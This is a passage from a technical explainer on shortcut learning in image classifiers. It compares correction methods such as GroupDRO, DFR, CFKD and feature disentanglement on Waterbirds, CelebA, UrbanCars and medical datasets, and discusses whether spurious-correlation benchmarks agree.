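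The evidence therefore still supports the claim that ImageNet-trained CNNs favour local structure over the shape of the whole object, and the low anagram score is better evidence for it than the original experiment. The popular version of the claim, that they recognise objects mainly by surface pattern, is not well supported. Reducing texture lowers accuracy, particularly when a network has to distinguish 1,000 classes, but disrupting the parts of objects lowers it much more, even if the real difference is smaller than the published one.

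A network's preference for texture in conflict images also does not show how much it relies on texture in normal ones. The standard ResNet-50 chose texture in 78% of the decisions that counted towards its shape bias, yet it kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter removed about half of the texture. The suppression test has the opposite limitation, because a feature can seem unimportant when other features are enough. People kept 97% of their accuracy when Burgert and colleagues disrupted the global shape of objects. They did not need whole shapes for those photographs, but they are able to use them, since they can solve the anagrams, where only the global arrangement distinguishes the two animals.

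## Do training methods aimed at a known shortcut make a model robust?

A developer who knows that a network relies on the background can change its training to discourage this. One option is to augment the data by altering the backgrounds, if a program can do that for every image. Another is to keep the original images and train with group labels, which record each image's spurious feature and class.

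### Waterbirds and CelebA

Researchers usually test these methods on two datasets. In one of them, Waterbirds, a network has to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the background matches the bird in about 95% of the training images.

| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists these four sizes but assigns them to the groups in reverse order. The table follows Sagawa and colleagues, who made the dataset and identify the 56 images as waterbirds on land.

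In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the network has to tell blond hair from dark hair, and gender is the spurious feature. Of the 162,770 training images, only 1,387 show blond men, the smallest of the four groups. CelebA is a more natural test than Waterbirds because its images are ordinary photographs, but Delzer and Bender warn that some of its labels are inconsistent or wrong. The size of the smallest group is a poor guide to difficulty. That group is about 25 times larger in CelebA than in Waterbirds, yet the ERM-trained network of Sagawa and colleagues had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA and 60.0% on Waterbirds.

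### Giving the rare groups more weight

The simplest correction is reweighting by group size. Under ERM, the 3,498 landbirds on land count far more than the 56 waterbirds on land. Reweighting first averages the loss within each group and then averages over the m groups:

θ(reweighted) = the θ that minimises (1/m) · Σ L(θ; g)

Here L(θ; g) is the average loss over the training images in group g. Each waterbird on land now counts about 62 times as much as each landbird on land. Oversampling has a similar effect, because the network trains on images from the rare groups more often. Subsampling discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which would leave only 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds. All three versions need a group label for every training image.

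Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average over groups with the maximum:

θ(DRO) = the θ that minimises max over g of L(θ; g)

For any candidate parameters, the maximum is the highest loss of any group. The goal is to find the parameters that make it as low as possible. This also guards against any change in the groups' proportions, because the average loss of a mixture of groups cannot exceed the loss of its worst group.

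Suppose network A has a loss of 0.05 on the majority group, which makes up 95% of the images, and 2.0 on the minority. Network B has a loss of 0.3 on both. ERM minimizes the average loss, which is about 0.15 for A and 0.3 for B, so it selects A. GroupDRO minimizes the highest group loss, which is 2.0 for A and 0.3 for B, so it selects B. Reweighting also selects B in this case, but its weights depend only on group size, whereas GroupDRO will concentrate on a large group if that group has the highest loss. In practice, GroupDRO trains on images from all groups at every step and gives more weight to groups whose loss has been high.

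Both methods can fail with large networks. With standard settings, the network trained by ERM on Waterbirds classified all the training images correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Once the loss is close to zero in every group, it makes little difference whether the objective uses the average loss or the maximum. But a network can fit a few rare training images without learning a rule that works on new ones, so worst-group accuracy on test images can stay low.

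Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined GroupDRO with stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data perfectly. They either penalised large parameters up to 10,000 times more heavily than usual or stopped training early. The table shows worst-group accuracy on test images.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
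| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation makes ERM worse, because a network that cannot fit every image can keep its average loss low by getting the rare ones wrong. Comparing the two methods in the last row therefore overstates the benefit of GroupDRO, since a developer who cared about the worst group would not choose an ERM network that scores 6.7% on it. GroupDRO beats the best ERM result in the table by 26 points on Waterbirds and 47 on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues' ERM network reached 73.8% on a dataset built like Waterbirds, which would reduce the Waterbirds gain to about 12 points. Average accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 97.3% with standard ERM to 93.2% with early-stopped GroupDRO.

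Even with strong regularisation, GroupDRO's accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points between training and test images in the smallest group (waterbirds on land), but by only 1.0 point in the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This term is about eight times larger for the smallest group than for the largest, so the optimiser keeps reducing the small group's training loss even when it is already low.

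GroupDRO and reweighting both need a group label on every training image. The developer also needs group labels on the validation images to choose the penalty or the stopping point by worst-group accuracy. Neither method needs group labels once the network is in use.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues argue that retraining the whole network is often unnecessary, because an ERM-trained network has usually learned the right features and merely gives them too little weight. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

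1. Train a network by ERM on the full training set.
2. Freeze every layer except the last, which combines the network's internal features into a score for each class.
3. Collect a small set with the same number of images from each group, preferably images that the network has not trained on.
4. Train a new last layer on this balanced set.

Only the images in the balanced set and any validation images used to choose settings need group labels. Retraining the last layer takes minutes, even for networks trained on ImageNet.

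To check whether ERM-trained networks had learned the right features, Kirichenko and colleagues tested them on Waterbirds images with a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on birds against grey. For a network whose training data contained no exceptions to the link between bird and background, worst-group accuracy rose from 38.4% to 94%. All these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so they may have learned some of the bird features there.

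Results were more mixed for networks trained from scratch. Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a digit stacked above a second picture, like those on which Shah and colleagues' networks relied on the digit and ignored the vehicle below. When the top digit always matched the label in training, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer trained on balanced data could still recover the second feature well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but less well if it was a vehicle. When the top digit did not match the label in 1% or 5% of the training images, the new layer recovered all three kinds of feature with nearly the best possible accuracy. DFR therefore works best when the training data contain at least a few such exceptions, or when the right feature is not much harder to learn than the shortcut.

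Kirichenko and colleagues report that DFR matches or beats more expensive methods on the standard benchmarks. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) applies DFR to medical data and finds that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Eight images of each rare kind

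In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested DFR and GroupDRO under much harder conditions. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, with eight training and two validation images in each minority group. They trained ResNet-18 networks by ERM from random starting parameters, then applied five correction methods to the same networks.

The other three methods use techniques for explaining a network's decisions. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that separates images with the spurious feature from those without it, and removes the component along that direction. RR-ClArC trains the network further and penalises its sensitivity to that direction. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to change each image slightly until the network changes its answer. A teacher, who may be a human expert, then judges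 whether the true class has changed. If a bolder watermark has changed the network's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling", the altered face joins the training set with the label "not smiling".

The table gives worst-group accuracy for six of the nine datasets. The methods that need group labels had the correct ones.

| Task (spurious feature) | ERM | DFR | GroupDRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
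|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 37.3% | 53.6% | 88.3% |
| Smiling (watermark) | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 32.6% | 51.2% |
| Blond hair (gender) | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 38.8% | 55.8% | 52.1% |
| Cancer in tissue, two minority groups (hospital's colour cast) | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 68.7% | 45.9% |
| Cancer in tissue, one minority group (hospital's colour cast) | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 65.3% | 54.9% | 36.2% |
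| Maturity of ovarian follicles (size) | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Correction usually helped, but no method was reliable. CFKD had the highest mean accuracy over the four groups on six of the nine datasets, yet it lowered worst-group accuracy on one version of the cancer task. GroupDRO gained about one point on the CelebA blond-hair task, compared with 47 points in experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, whose training set had 1,387 blond men.

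DFR's results were weak because it had to reuse training images, although its inventors recommend new ones. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to use the same data. The balanced set usually had 32 images, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer had almost nothing to learn from. The follicle dataset allowed 93 images per group, of which the network initially classified only 81.6% correctly, and DFR had the best worst-group accuracy there. GroupDRO was also at a disadvantage, because it had to correct a network that already relied on the shortcut instead of training one from the start.

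CFKD's teacher in these experiments was a network trained on a balanced version of each dataset, which gave CFKD information from many more images of the rare groups than the other methods had. Delzer and Bender justify this teacher as a substitute for a human expert who can recognise the true class. That is reasonable for smiles, but less certain for tissue samples altered by an image generator. Bender also helped to develop CFKD, so an independent team still needs to confirm its success.

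The study also tested whether software could supply the group labels. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) makes a heatmap of which parts of each image influenced the network's answer, then clusters similar heatmaps. A person can then decide which clusters reflect the shortcut. The method produced usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. It worked almost perfectly for background brightness but failed completely for gender. Some clusters reflected other patterns, such as a black bar across a few tissue images.

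Errors in the group labels could undo a correction. On the cancer task with one minority group, GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 75.6% with correct labels to 38.6% with labels from SpRAy, which is below the uncorrected network's. Chance also affected the results, because accuracy on a minority group with two validation images can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Medical images with the correlation reversed

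*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) started from much larger datasets, with about 40,000 to 100,000 training images each. One task was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious feature. Another was to detect drusen (deposits in the eye) in retinal scans, where the spurious feature was an artificial filter that imitated scanner noise. A third dataset used handwritten digits with thin or thick strokes.

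The training images were selected so that the spurious feature matched the label in 95% of them. The networks were tested on a balanced set and an inverted set, in which 95% of the images show the combinations that were rare in training. A network that relies on the shortcut will usually be wrong on the inverted set.

Feature disentanglement tries to store the disease and the spurious feature in separate parts of a network's internal representation. Each image becomes four numbers. The first pair, z₁, must predict the disease, and the second pair, z₂, must predict the spurious feature. Training minimises

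classification loss + λ · D(z₁, z₂)

where D measures the statistical dependence between the pairs and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The study compared several versions of D, including distance correlation and an estimate of mutual information. Both are zero when the pairs are independent. An adversarial method instead trains the representation so that a second classifier cannot read the spurious feature from it.

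The table gives the AUC for detecting the disease. Rebalancing means oversampling the rare groups.

| Method | X-rays, balanced | X-rays, inverted | Retina, balanced | Retina, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
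| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

On the inverted X-rays, the ERM network ranked patients slightly worse than chance. Rebalancing alone corrected nearly all of this deficit, and the best disentanglement methods raised the score by only another 0.01, less than the variation between training runs. Their advantage over rebalancing alone was larger on the retinal scans. Mutual information worked well without rebalancing, but it took 76 minutes to train on those scans, compared with 10 minutes for distance correlation with rebalancing.

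Rebalancing improved the predictions but did not remove the spurious feature from the representation. On the X-rays, a simple classifier could still predict the patient's sex from z₁ with 67% accuracy after rebalancing alone, compared with 85% after ERM and 54% after distance correlation with rebalancing.

The benefit depends on how strong the correlation is. On the digits, the methods gave no substantial improvement unless the spurious feature matched the label in more than 85% of the training images. All of them needed a label for the spurious feature on every training image. Müller and Berens tested only one known shortcut at a time, and they caution that a network may switch to another once a developer has dealt with the first.

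### Two shortcuts in one picture

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested this possibility with a dataset called UrbanCars. Each image shows a car in the centre, a second object on the right and a background. The network has to tell urban cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. The backgrounds and second objects are also either urban, such as alleys and fire hydrants, or country, such as forest roads and cows.

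In the training images, the background matches the car in 95% of cases, and the object independently matches the car in 95%. Both match in 90.25% of the images, only the background in 4.75%, only the object in 4.75%, and neither in 0.25%. The car, background and object each have two possible values, which makes eight groups.

Li and colleagues first measured accuracy with each group weighted by its share of the training data. They then calculated how many percentage points accuracy dropped on images with an unusual background, an unusual object or both. They gave some methods labels for only one of these two spurious features.

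| Method | Labels supplied | Ordinary accuracy | Drop, unusual background | Drop, unusual object | Drop, both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None in training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| GroupDRO | Background | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| GroupDRO | Object | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| GroupDRO | Both | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
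| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 4.7 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| DFR | Background | 97.4% | 9.8 | 13.6 | 58.9 |
| DFR | Object | 97.4% | 19.1 | 8.6 | 64.9 |
| DFR | Both | 89.7% | 10.7 | 6.9 | 45.2 |

When given labels for only one feature, every method in the table made the network rely less on that feature and more on the other. Li and colleagues compare this to Whac-A-Mole, the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. This happens because balancing the backgrounds removes their link with the car, but the object still matches the car in 95% of the remaining images, so the network can still lower its loss by using the object. In Sarkar's artificial scenes, too, models became more sensitive to one factor after a correction for another.

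Partial labels could still help when both cues were unusual. Subtracting the drop from the ordinary accuracy shows that ERM got 28.4% of these images right. GroupDRO with labels for the background got 39.5% right, although its accuracy had fallen when only the object was unusual.

With labels for both features, accuracy on the hardest images rose to 75.2% for GroupDRO, 64.8% for subsampling and 44.5% for DFR. Subsampling has the smallest drop from ordinary accuracy, but only because its ordinary accuracy is so low. It discards about 99% of the training images to make all eight groups as small as the rarest. Each additional spurious feature with two values doubles the number of groups, so this problem gets worse as the list of known shortcuts grows.

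Methods that infer the groups had similar trouble. Just Train Twice (JTT) treats the images that an early version of the network gets wrong as members of the rare groups, and gives them more weight when training the final network. On UrbanCars, the ERM network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6% after one pass through the training data. After the second pass, both figures were about 71%. JTT's result therefore depended on which pass the early network came from. The drop was 8.1 points for unusual backgrounds and 13.3 for unusual objects with the network from the first pass, and 23.3 and 5.3 points with the network from the second.

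### A watermark in ImageNet

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many training photographs in the "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, but none of the validation photographs in that class do. Their ImageNet-W test adds a similar transparent watermark to every validation image. On this test, a standard ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points across all the models they tested.

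The rise on cartons is strong evidence of a shortcut, but the overall fall in accuracy reflects more than that. ResNet-50 lost 26.7 percentage points of accuracy, while the average probability it assigned to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so many of its new errors must have been predictions of other classes. This may be because the watermark covers the middle of the picture.

The Whac-A-Mole effect is much weaker on ImageNet than on UrbanCars. Training on stylised images, which reduces reliance on texture, lowered the accuracy drop on them from 69.4 to 64.0 points. It also increased the drop in a background test from 5.2 to 5.7 points and the accuracy gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points. Each class has only 50 validation images, so the 6-point increase amounts to three images. These experiments retrained only the last layer, which may have limited both the benefits and the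 side effects.

### One last layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, uses one type of data augmentation for each known shortcut. On ImageNet, one augmentation changes the texture, another changes the background, and a third adds watermarks. Training a single classifier on all the altered images can fail, because changing an image's texture may make a watermark in it stand out more. The method therefore trains a separate last layer for each augmentation and one for unaltered images, all on the same internal features. Another small classifier estimates which type of alteration an image most resembles, and the network weights the last layers' predictions accordingly.

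On UrbanCars, the augmentation swaps backgrounds and objects between the two classes of car. Ordinary accuracy was 96.7%. It fell by 2.1 points when the background was unusual, by 2.7 when the object was unusual, and by 5.9, to 90.8%, when both were. ERM's accuracy on images with both was 28.4%. On ImageNet, the augmentation reduced the drop in accuracy caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points, and the drop in the background test from 5.2 to 3.8. Accuracy on stylised images was still 61.0 points below ordinary accuracy, so the method reduced reliance on texture far less.

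Last Layer Ensemble does not need group labels for training, but the developer has to know the number and type of shortcuts. The developer also needs a program that can alter each spurious feature without changing the object. This is fairly easy for backgrounds and watermarks. It would be much harder for gender in a portrait or the hospital where an X-ray was taken, because the evidence is spread over the whole picture. The ImageNet results come from tests that closely resemble the augmentations, so they give little information about how the method would handle an unexpected kind of change.

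### What the developer has to know in advance

These methods can greatly reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut, but someone has to supply information that the training images lack. GroupDRO, reweighting and disentanglement need a label for the spurious feature on every training image, while DFR needs such labels only for a small balanced set. Last Layer Ensemble uses a program that alters the feature instead of these labels. CFKD needs neither, but it relies on a teacher who already knows how to classify the images correctly.

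Even methods such as JTT, which infer the groups from a network's errors, benefited from knowing the groups on UrbanCars, because Li and colleagues chose the stopping point for every method by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation images. They also cite a theoretical result that no method can remove shortcuts without some prior assumption about them. The fully correlated training sets in DiagViB-6 are a simple case of this.

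An incomplete list of shortcuts also makes the remaining ones harder to notice. A developer who had labelled only the backgrounds in UrbanCars would see GroupDRO reduce the accuracy drop on unusual backgrounds from about 15 points to 4. The drop on unusual objects would rise from about 11 points to 27, but the developer could not measure this rise without labels for the objects.

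## Do the benchmarks that rank these methods agree?

A developer who cannot try every correction method on a new dataset will probably choose the one with the best benchmark scores. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that this choice depends on the benchmark. Scores on Waterbirds correlate negatively with scores on NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals, plants and objects in various settings. The best method on Waterbirds is the second worst on NICO++. Even scores on Waterbirds and CelebA agree only mildly.

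### How strong is the disagreement?

The scores come from SubpopBench, a library of datasets and correction methods. In *Change is Hard* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for it on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They count 20 methods, while Bell and colleagues count 22. The table gives the published worst-group accuracy of eight methods when group labels were available.

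| Method | Waterbirds | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | 91.0% | 23.7% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 42.7% |
| Reweighting | 86.9% | 41.9% |
| CRT | 79.7% | 43.3% |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 37.8% |
| ReWeightCRT | 78.4% | 23.3% |
| Focal loss | 71.6% | 36.7% |
| ERM | 69.1% | 37.6% |

LISA trains on blends of two images. CRT and ReWeightCRT retrain only the last layer, CRT with balanced sampling and ReWeightCRT with a weighted loss. Focal loss gives less weight to images that the network already classifies well.

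Over the 19 methods in the published tables, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is about −0.15, but removing DFR raises it to about 0.18. Yang and colleagues also published results for networks trained and selected without group labels, where the methods can balance only the classes. In that setting, DFR is the best method on both datasets and the correlation is about 0.39, but without DFR it is about −0.1. A method's Waterbirds score therefore gives little information about its NICO++ score, though these results don't show that the two benchmarks rank methods in opposite orders.

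The NICO++ worst-group scores are also noisy. The dataset has 60 classes and six settings (autumn, dim, grass, outdoor, rock and water), so worst-group accuracy is the lowest of up to 360 group accuracies, each measured on about 50 test images or fewer. On Waterbirds, it is the lowest of four. CRT and ReWeightCRT are nearly the same method and have similar average accuracies on NICO++ (85.2% and 85.0%), but their worst-group accuracies differ by 20 points. DFR's poor result looks less like noise, because its average accuracy was also low, at 75.6% compared with 84.5% for ERM.

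Bell and colleagues used these published scores to show the disagreement, but reran the methods for the rest of their study, and the winners changed. LISA came first on Waterbirds with 86.98%, ahead of DFR. Focal loss came first on NICO++ with 37.78%, although it was among the five lowest methods in the published table. One likely reason is that the published scores belong to the models that did best on the test images, whereas the reruns selected models by worst-group accuracy on validation images. A ranking that changes this much between two versions of the same experiment can't correlate strongly with any other ranking.

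The rule for choosing a model can matter more than the method. On six datasets, Yang and colleagues found that stopping training at the highest overall validation accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15 points, compared with stopping at the best point for the test images. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worst class, which needs no group labels, lowered it by only 1.8 points.

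### Datasets with different purposes

The disagreement is less surprising given the purpose of each dataset. *NICO++* (2022) tests domain generalisation, which is whether a network trained on photographs from some settings can recognise the same kinds of object in others. When Yang and colleagues adapted it for SubpopBench, they removed from the training set every combination of class and setting that had fewer than 75 images, and kept those images for validation and testing. Networks therefore have to handle combinations that never occur in training, as in several of the DiagViB-6 studies.

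ImageNetBG contains nine broad classes from ImageNet. Networks train on ordinary photographs, and the test images show the objects on swapped backgrounds. The dataset has no background labels, so SubpopBench treats each class as a group.

Yang and colleagues distinguish four kinds of shift between training and test data: spurious correlation, class imbalance, attribute imbalance (some backgrounds or settings are rare) and attribute generalisation (some are missing from training). They list Waterbirds and CelebA under spurious correlation, but not NICO++ or ImageNetBG. Existing methods consistently beat ERM only on spurious correlation and class imbalance. Balancing the data used to train the last layer, for example, raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations and by 11.9 on those with class imbalance. It made no difference on attribute imbalance and lowered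 accuracy by 0.4 points on attribute generalisation. Some of the disagreement that Bell and colleagues report is therefore between benchmarks that test different problems.

### Three requirements

Researchers nonetheless use all these datasets to compare methods against spurious correlations, so Bell and colleagues set three requirements for a meaningful benchmark:

- **ERM failure:** ordinary training must do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of an ERM-trained network's accuracy across groups.
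- **Discriminative power:** different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- **Convergent validity:** the benchmark must agree with similar benchmarks and disagree with dissimilar ones.

Convergent validity comes from measurement theory. *BenchBrowser* (2026) applies a simpler version to other AI benchmarks, requiring only that tests of the same skill rank models in a similar order. Bell and colleagues also expect dissimilar benchmarks to disagree, so they need to quantify how similar two benchmarks are.

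### The statistic K

K measures how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation. It compares two networks on the worst group's test images. One is trained by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which lets it use the shortcut, and the other is trained with reweighting by group size, which penalises shortcut use.

The likelihood that a network assigns to a set of labels is the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct ones. K is the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods:

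K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, ERM network) ]

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this equals

K = Σ [ log p(reweighted; yᵢ) − log p(ERM; yᵢ) ]

where p is the probability that a network gives to the correct label yᵢ of image i. Suppose the worst group has three images, to whose correct labels the ERM network gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The reweighted network gives 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The likelihoods are 0.01 and 0.18, their ratio is 18, and the natural logarithm of 18 is about 2.89, or 0.96 per image.

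K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds, −0.01 for ImageNetBG and −0.47 for NICO++. The formula gives a total, but these published values are probably averages per image, because a total of 1.32 spread over hundreds of images would be a negligible difference. If they are averages, the reweighted network typically gives the correct label about 11 times the probability that the ERM network does on CelebA, and 3.7 times on Waterbirds. The two networks give it about the same probability on ImageNetBG, and the reweighted network gives it a lower one on NICO++.

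### What mutual information leaves out

The usual measure of a spurious correlation is the mutual information between the label Y and the spurious feature A:

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) · log [ P(y, a) / (P(y) · P(a)) ]

In the cow example, where the background matches the animal 95% of the time, it is about 0.71 bits out of a possible 1. The formula contains only frequencies, so it reflects the feature's predictivity, but not its availability or how hard the true feature is to learn.

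Bell and colleagues illustrate the gap with coloured digits, where colour correlates with the label but the network receives the images in greyscale. The mutual information between colour and label is high, but the network cannot use colour. K would be close to zero, because there is no colour shortcut for reweighting to discourage.

They also showed this with Animals vs. Plants (AvP), a dataset they built from photographs taken in Asia and Europe, in which a network must tell animals from plants. Its groups are exactly as large as those of Waterbirds, so the mutual information is identical. But a simple classifier using a pretrained network's features could not tell the continents apart, and K is only 0.22.

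Several more checks gave the intended results. On altered versions of Waterbirds, K rose as the link between bird and background became stronger, fell when noise obscured the background, and rose when noise obscured the bird. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, has the same K as the original, 1.32. Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by GroupDRO gave nearly the same K values (correlation 0.97). However, K depends on the quality of the background labels, and it became less reliable as the team randomly changed more of them.

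### What else K picks up

A comparison with the SubpopBench results raises doubts that these checks do not address. In the table, normalised mutual information ranges from 0 to 1, and the last three columns give worst-group accuracy. Yang and colleagues used test data to select the models in the last column, which somewhat inflates their scores.

| Benchmark | K | Normalised mutual information | ERM | Reweighted by class | Reweighted by group |
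|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.39 | 0.11 | 57.6% | 69.6% | 89.7% |
| CheXpert | 1.35 | below 0.001 | 41.7% | 73.7% | 75.7% |
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 0.67 | 69.1% | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | no background labels | 76.8% | 76.8% | no background labels |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 0.04 | 35.0% | 25.0% | 41.9% |

CheXpert is a set of chest X-rays, with race and gender as the supposed spurious features. These features carry almost no information about the label, yet K is slightly higher than on Waterbirds. This probably reflects class imbalance more than a spurious correlation, because the two classes make up about 90% and 10% of the images, and reweighting by class alone achieves nearly the whole gain. On Waterbirds, reweighting by class barely helps. AvP, which has the same class sizes as Waterbirds, shows that a moderate imbalance does not always produce a high K.

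The value for ImageNetBG has a different problem. Without background labels, reweighting can use only the classes, which are all the same size. Every image therefore gets the same weight, so the reweighted network is a second ERM network and K has to be about zero whether or not networks rely on the backgrounds.

### Which benchmarks pass?

To test convergent validity, Bell and colleagues correlated the methods' scores on each pair of benchmarks and plotted the correlations against the difference in K. The correlation should fall as the difference grows. A benchmark's convergent validity score measures how steeply it falls, so Waterbirds' score of 0.41 means that its correlation with another benchmark drops by about 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

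| Benchmark | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (text) | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Coloured MNIST | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| AvP | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
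| MultiNLI (text) | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

In their reading, ImageNetBG fails all three requirements, while MultiNLI and AvP fail only convergent validity. AvP was meant to fail because it has no usable spurious correlation. They stress that they are not criticizing MultiNLI, which its creators intended for a different purpose.

The study gives no cut-offs for passing, but AvP passes on discriminative power with 2.96 and ImageNetBG fails with 2.16. ImageNetBG's score of 0.65 for ERM failure is also hard to reconcile with the published results, in which ERM reached 88.4% on average and 81.0% on the worst of nine equal-sized classes. Those figures imply a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points. That would still be the lowest in the table, but it measures gaps between classes, because gaps between backgrounds can't be measured without background labels.

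Each benchmark's convergent validity score is based on roughly ten pairings with other benchmarks. Waterbirds and Citybirds probably improved each other's scores, because they are near-copies with no difference in K and presumably strong agreement. The verdict on MultiNLI is especially uncertain. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that K is not comparable between the image network and the language network they used, so CivilComments is the only suitable comparison for MultiNLI.

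They count NICO++ as valid, even though its K is negative and they conclude that spurious correlation is not the main source of its difficulty. A benchmark can therefore meet all three requirements without testing mainly for shortcuts. Performance only has to differ between groups and between methods, and the benchmark has to disagree with others in proportion to the difference in K.

### Choosing a method for a new dataset

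Four methods had high median worst-group accuracy and varied little across benchmarks: CRT, reweighting, resampling and GroupDRO. All except GroupDRO simply balance the training data, though CRT does so only for the last layer. K still explained much of the remaining variation in many of the steadier methods, so their performance also depends on the kind of task.

Bell and colleagues propose a way to choose a method for a specific dataset. A developer calculates K for the new dataset, finds the valid benchmark with the closest K, and uses the method that did best on that benchmark. The researchers tested this by treating each benchmark in turn as the new dataset and comparing the chosen method with GroupDRO, which had the best average over all benchmarks, and resampling, which had the best average over the valid ones.

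| New dataset | GroupDRO | Resampling | Closest benchmark and its best method | Accuracy with that method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | CheXpert, class-balanced loss | 87.41% |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | Citybirds, reweighting | 73.95% |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | Waterbirds, LISA | 88.52% |
| Coloured MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | Waterbirds, LISA | 71.09% |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | Coloured MNIST, LISA | 72.31% |
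| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | MetaShift, resampling | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | Citybirds, reweighting | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | NICO++, focal loss | 59.25% |

The recipe gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting a tie on NICO++. Most of its gains were small, and on MetaShift it scored 7.69 points below resampling. On average across all eight, it beat GroupDRO by about 0.3 points but scored about 0.5 points below resampling. These results support leaving out invalid benchmarks before averaging better than they support relying on the single closest benchmark.

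Dollar Street was the only dataset in this test from outside the benchmarks. It contains photographs of household objects from around the world. The network had to identify 42 kinds of object, with geographic regions as the groups. The recipe scored 0.6 points higher than GroupDRO, but Bell and colleagues give no margin of error. The gain also depends on focal loss ranking first on NICO++, which it did in their reruns but not in the published results. They note that Dollar Street's K is low, and ask whether methods against spurious correlations are the right way to reduce a vision model's bias towards Western countries.

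K requires group labels for the training images and for the worst group's test images. A developer who has these labels could compare the correction methods directly on the new dataset. The recipe mainly saves computing time, since calculating K takes two training runs and a full comparison takes many more.

### Agreement and truth

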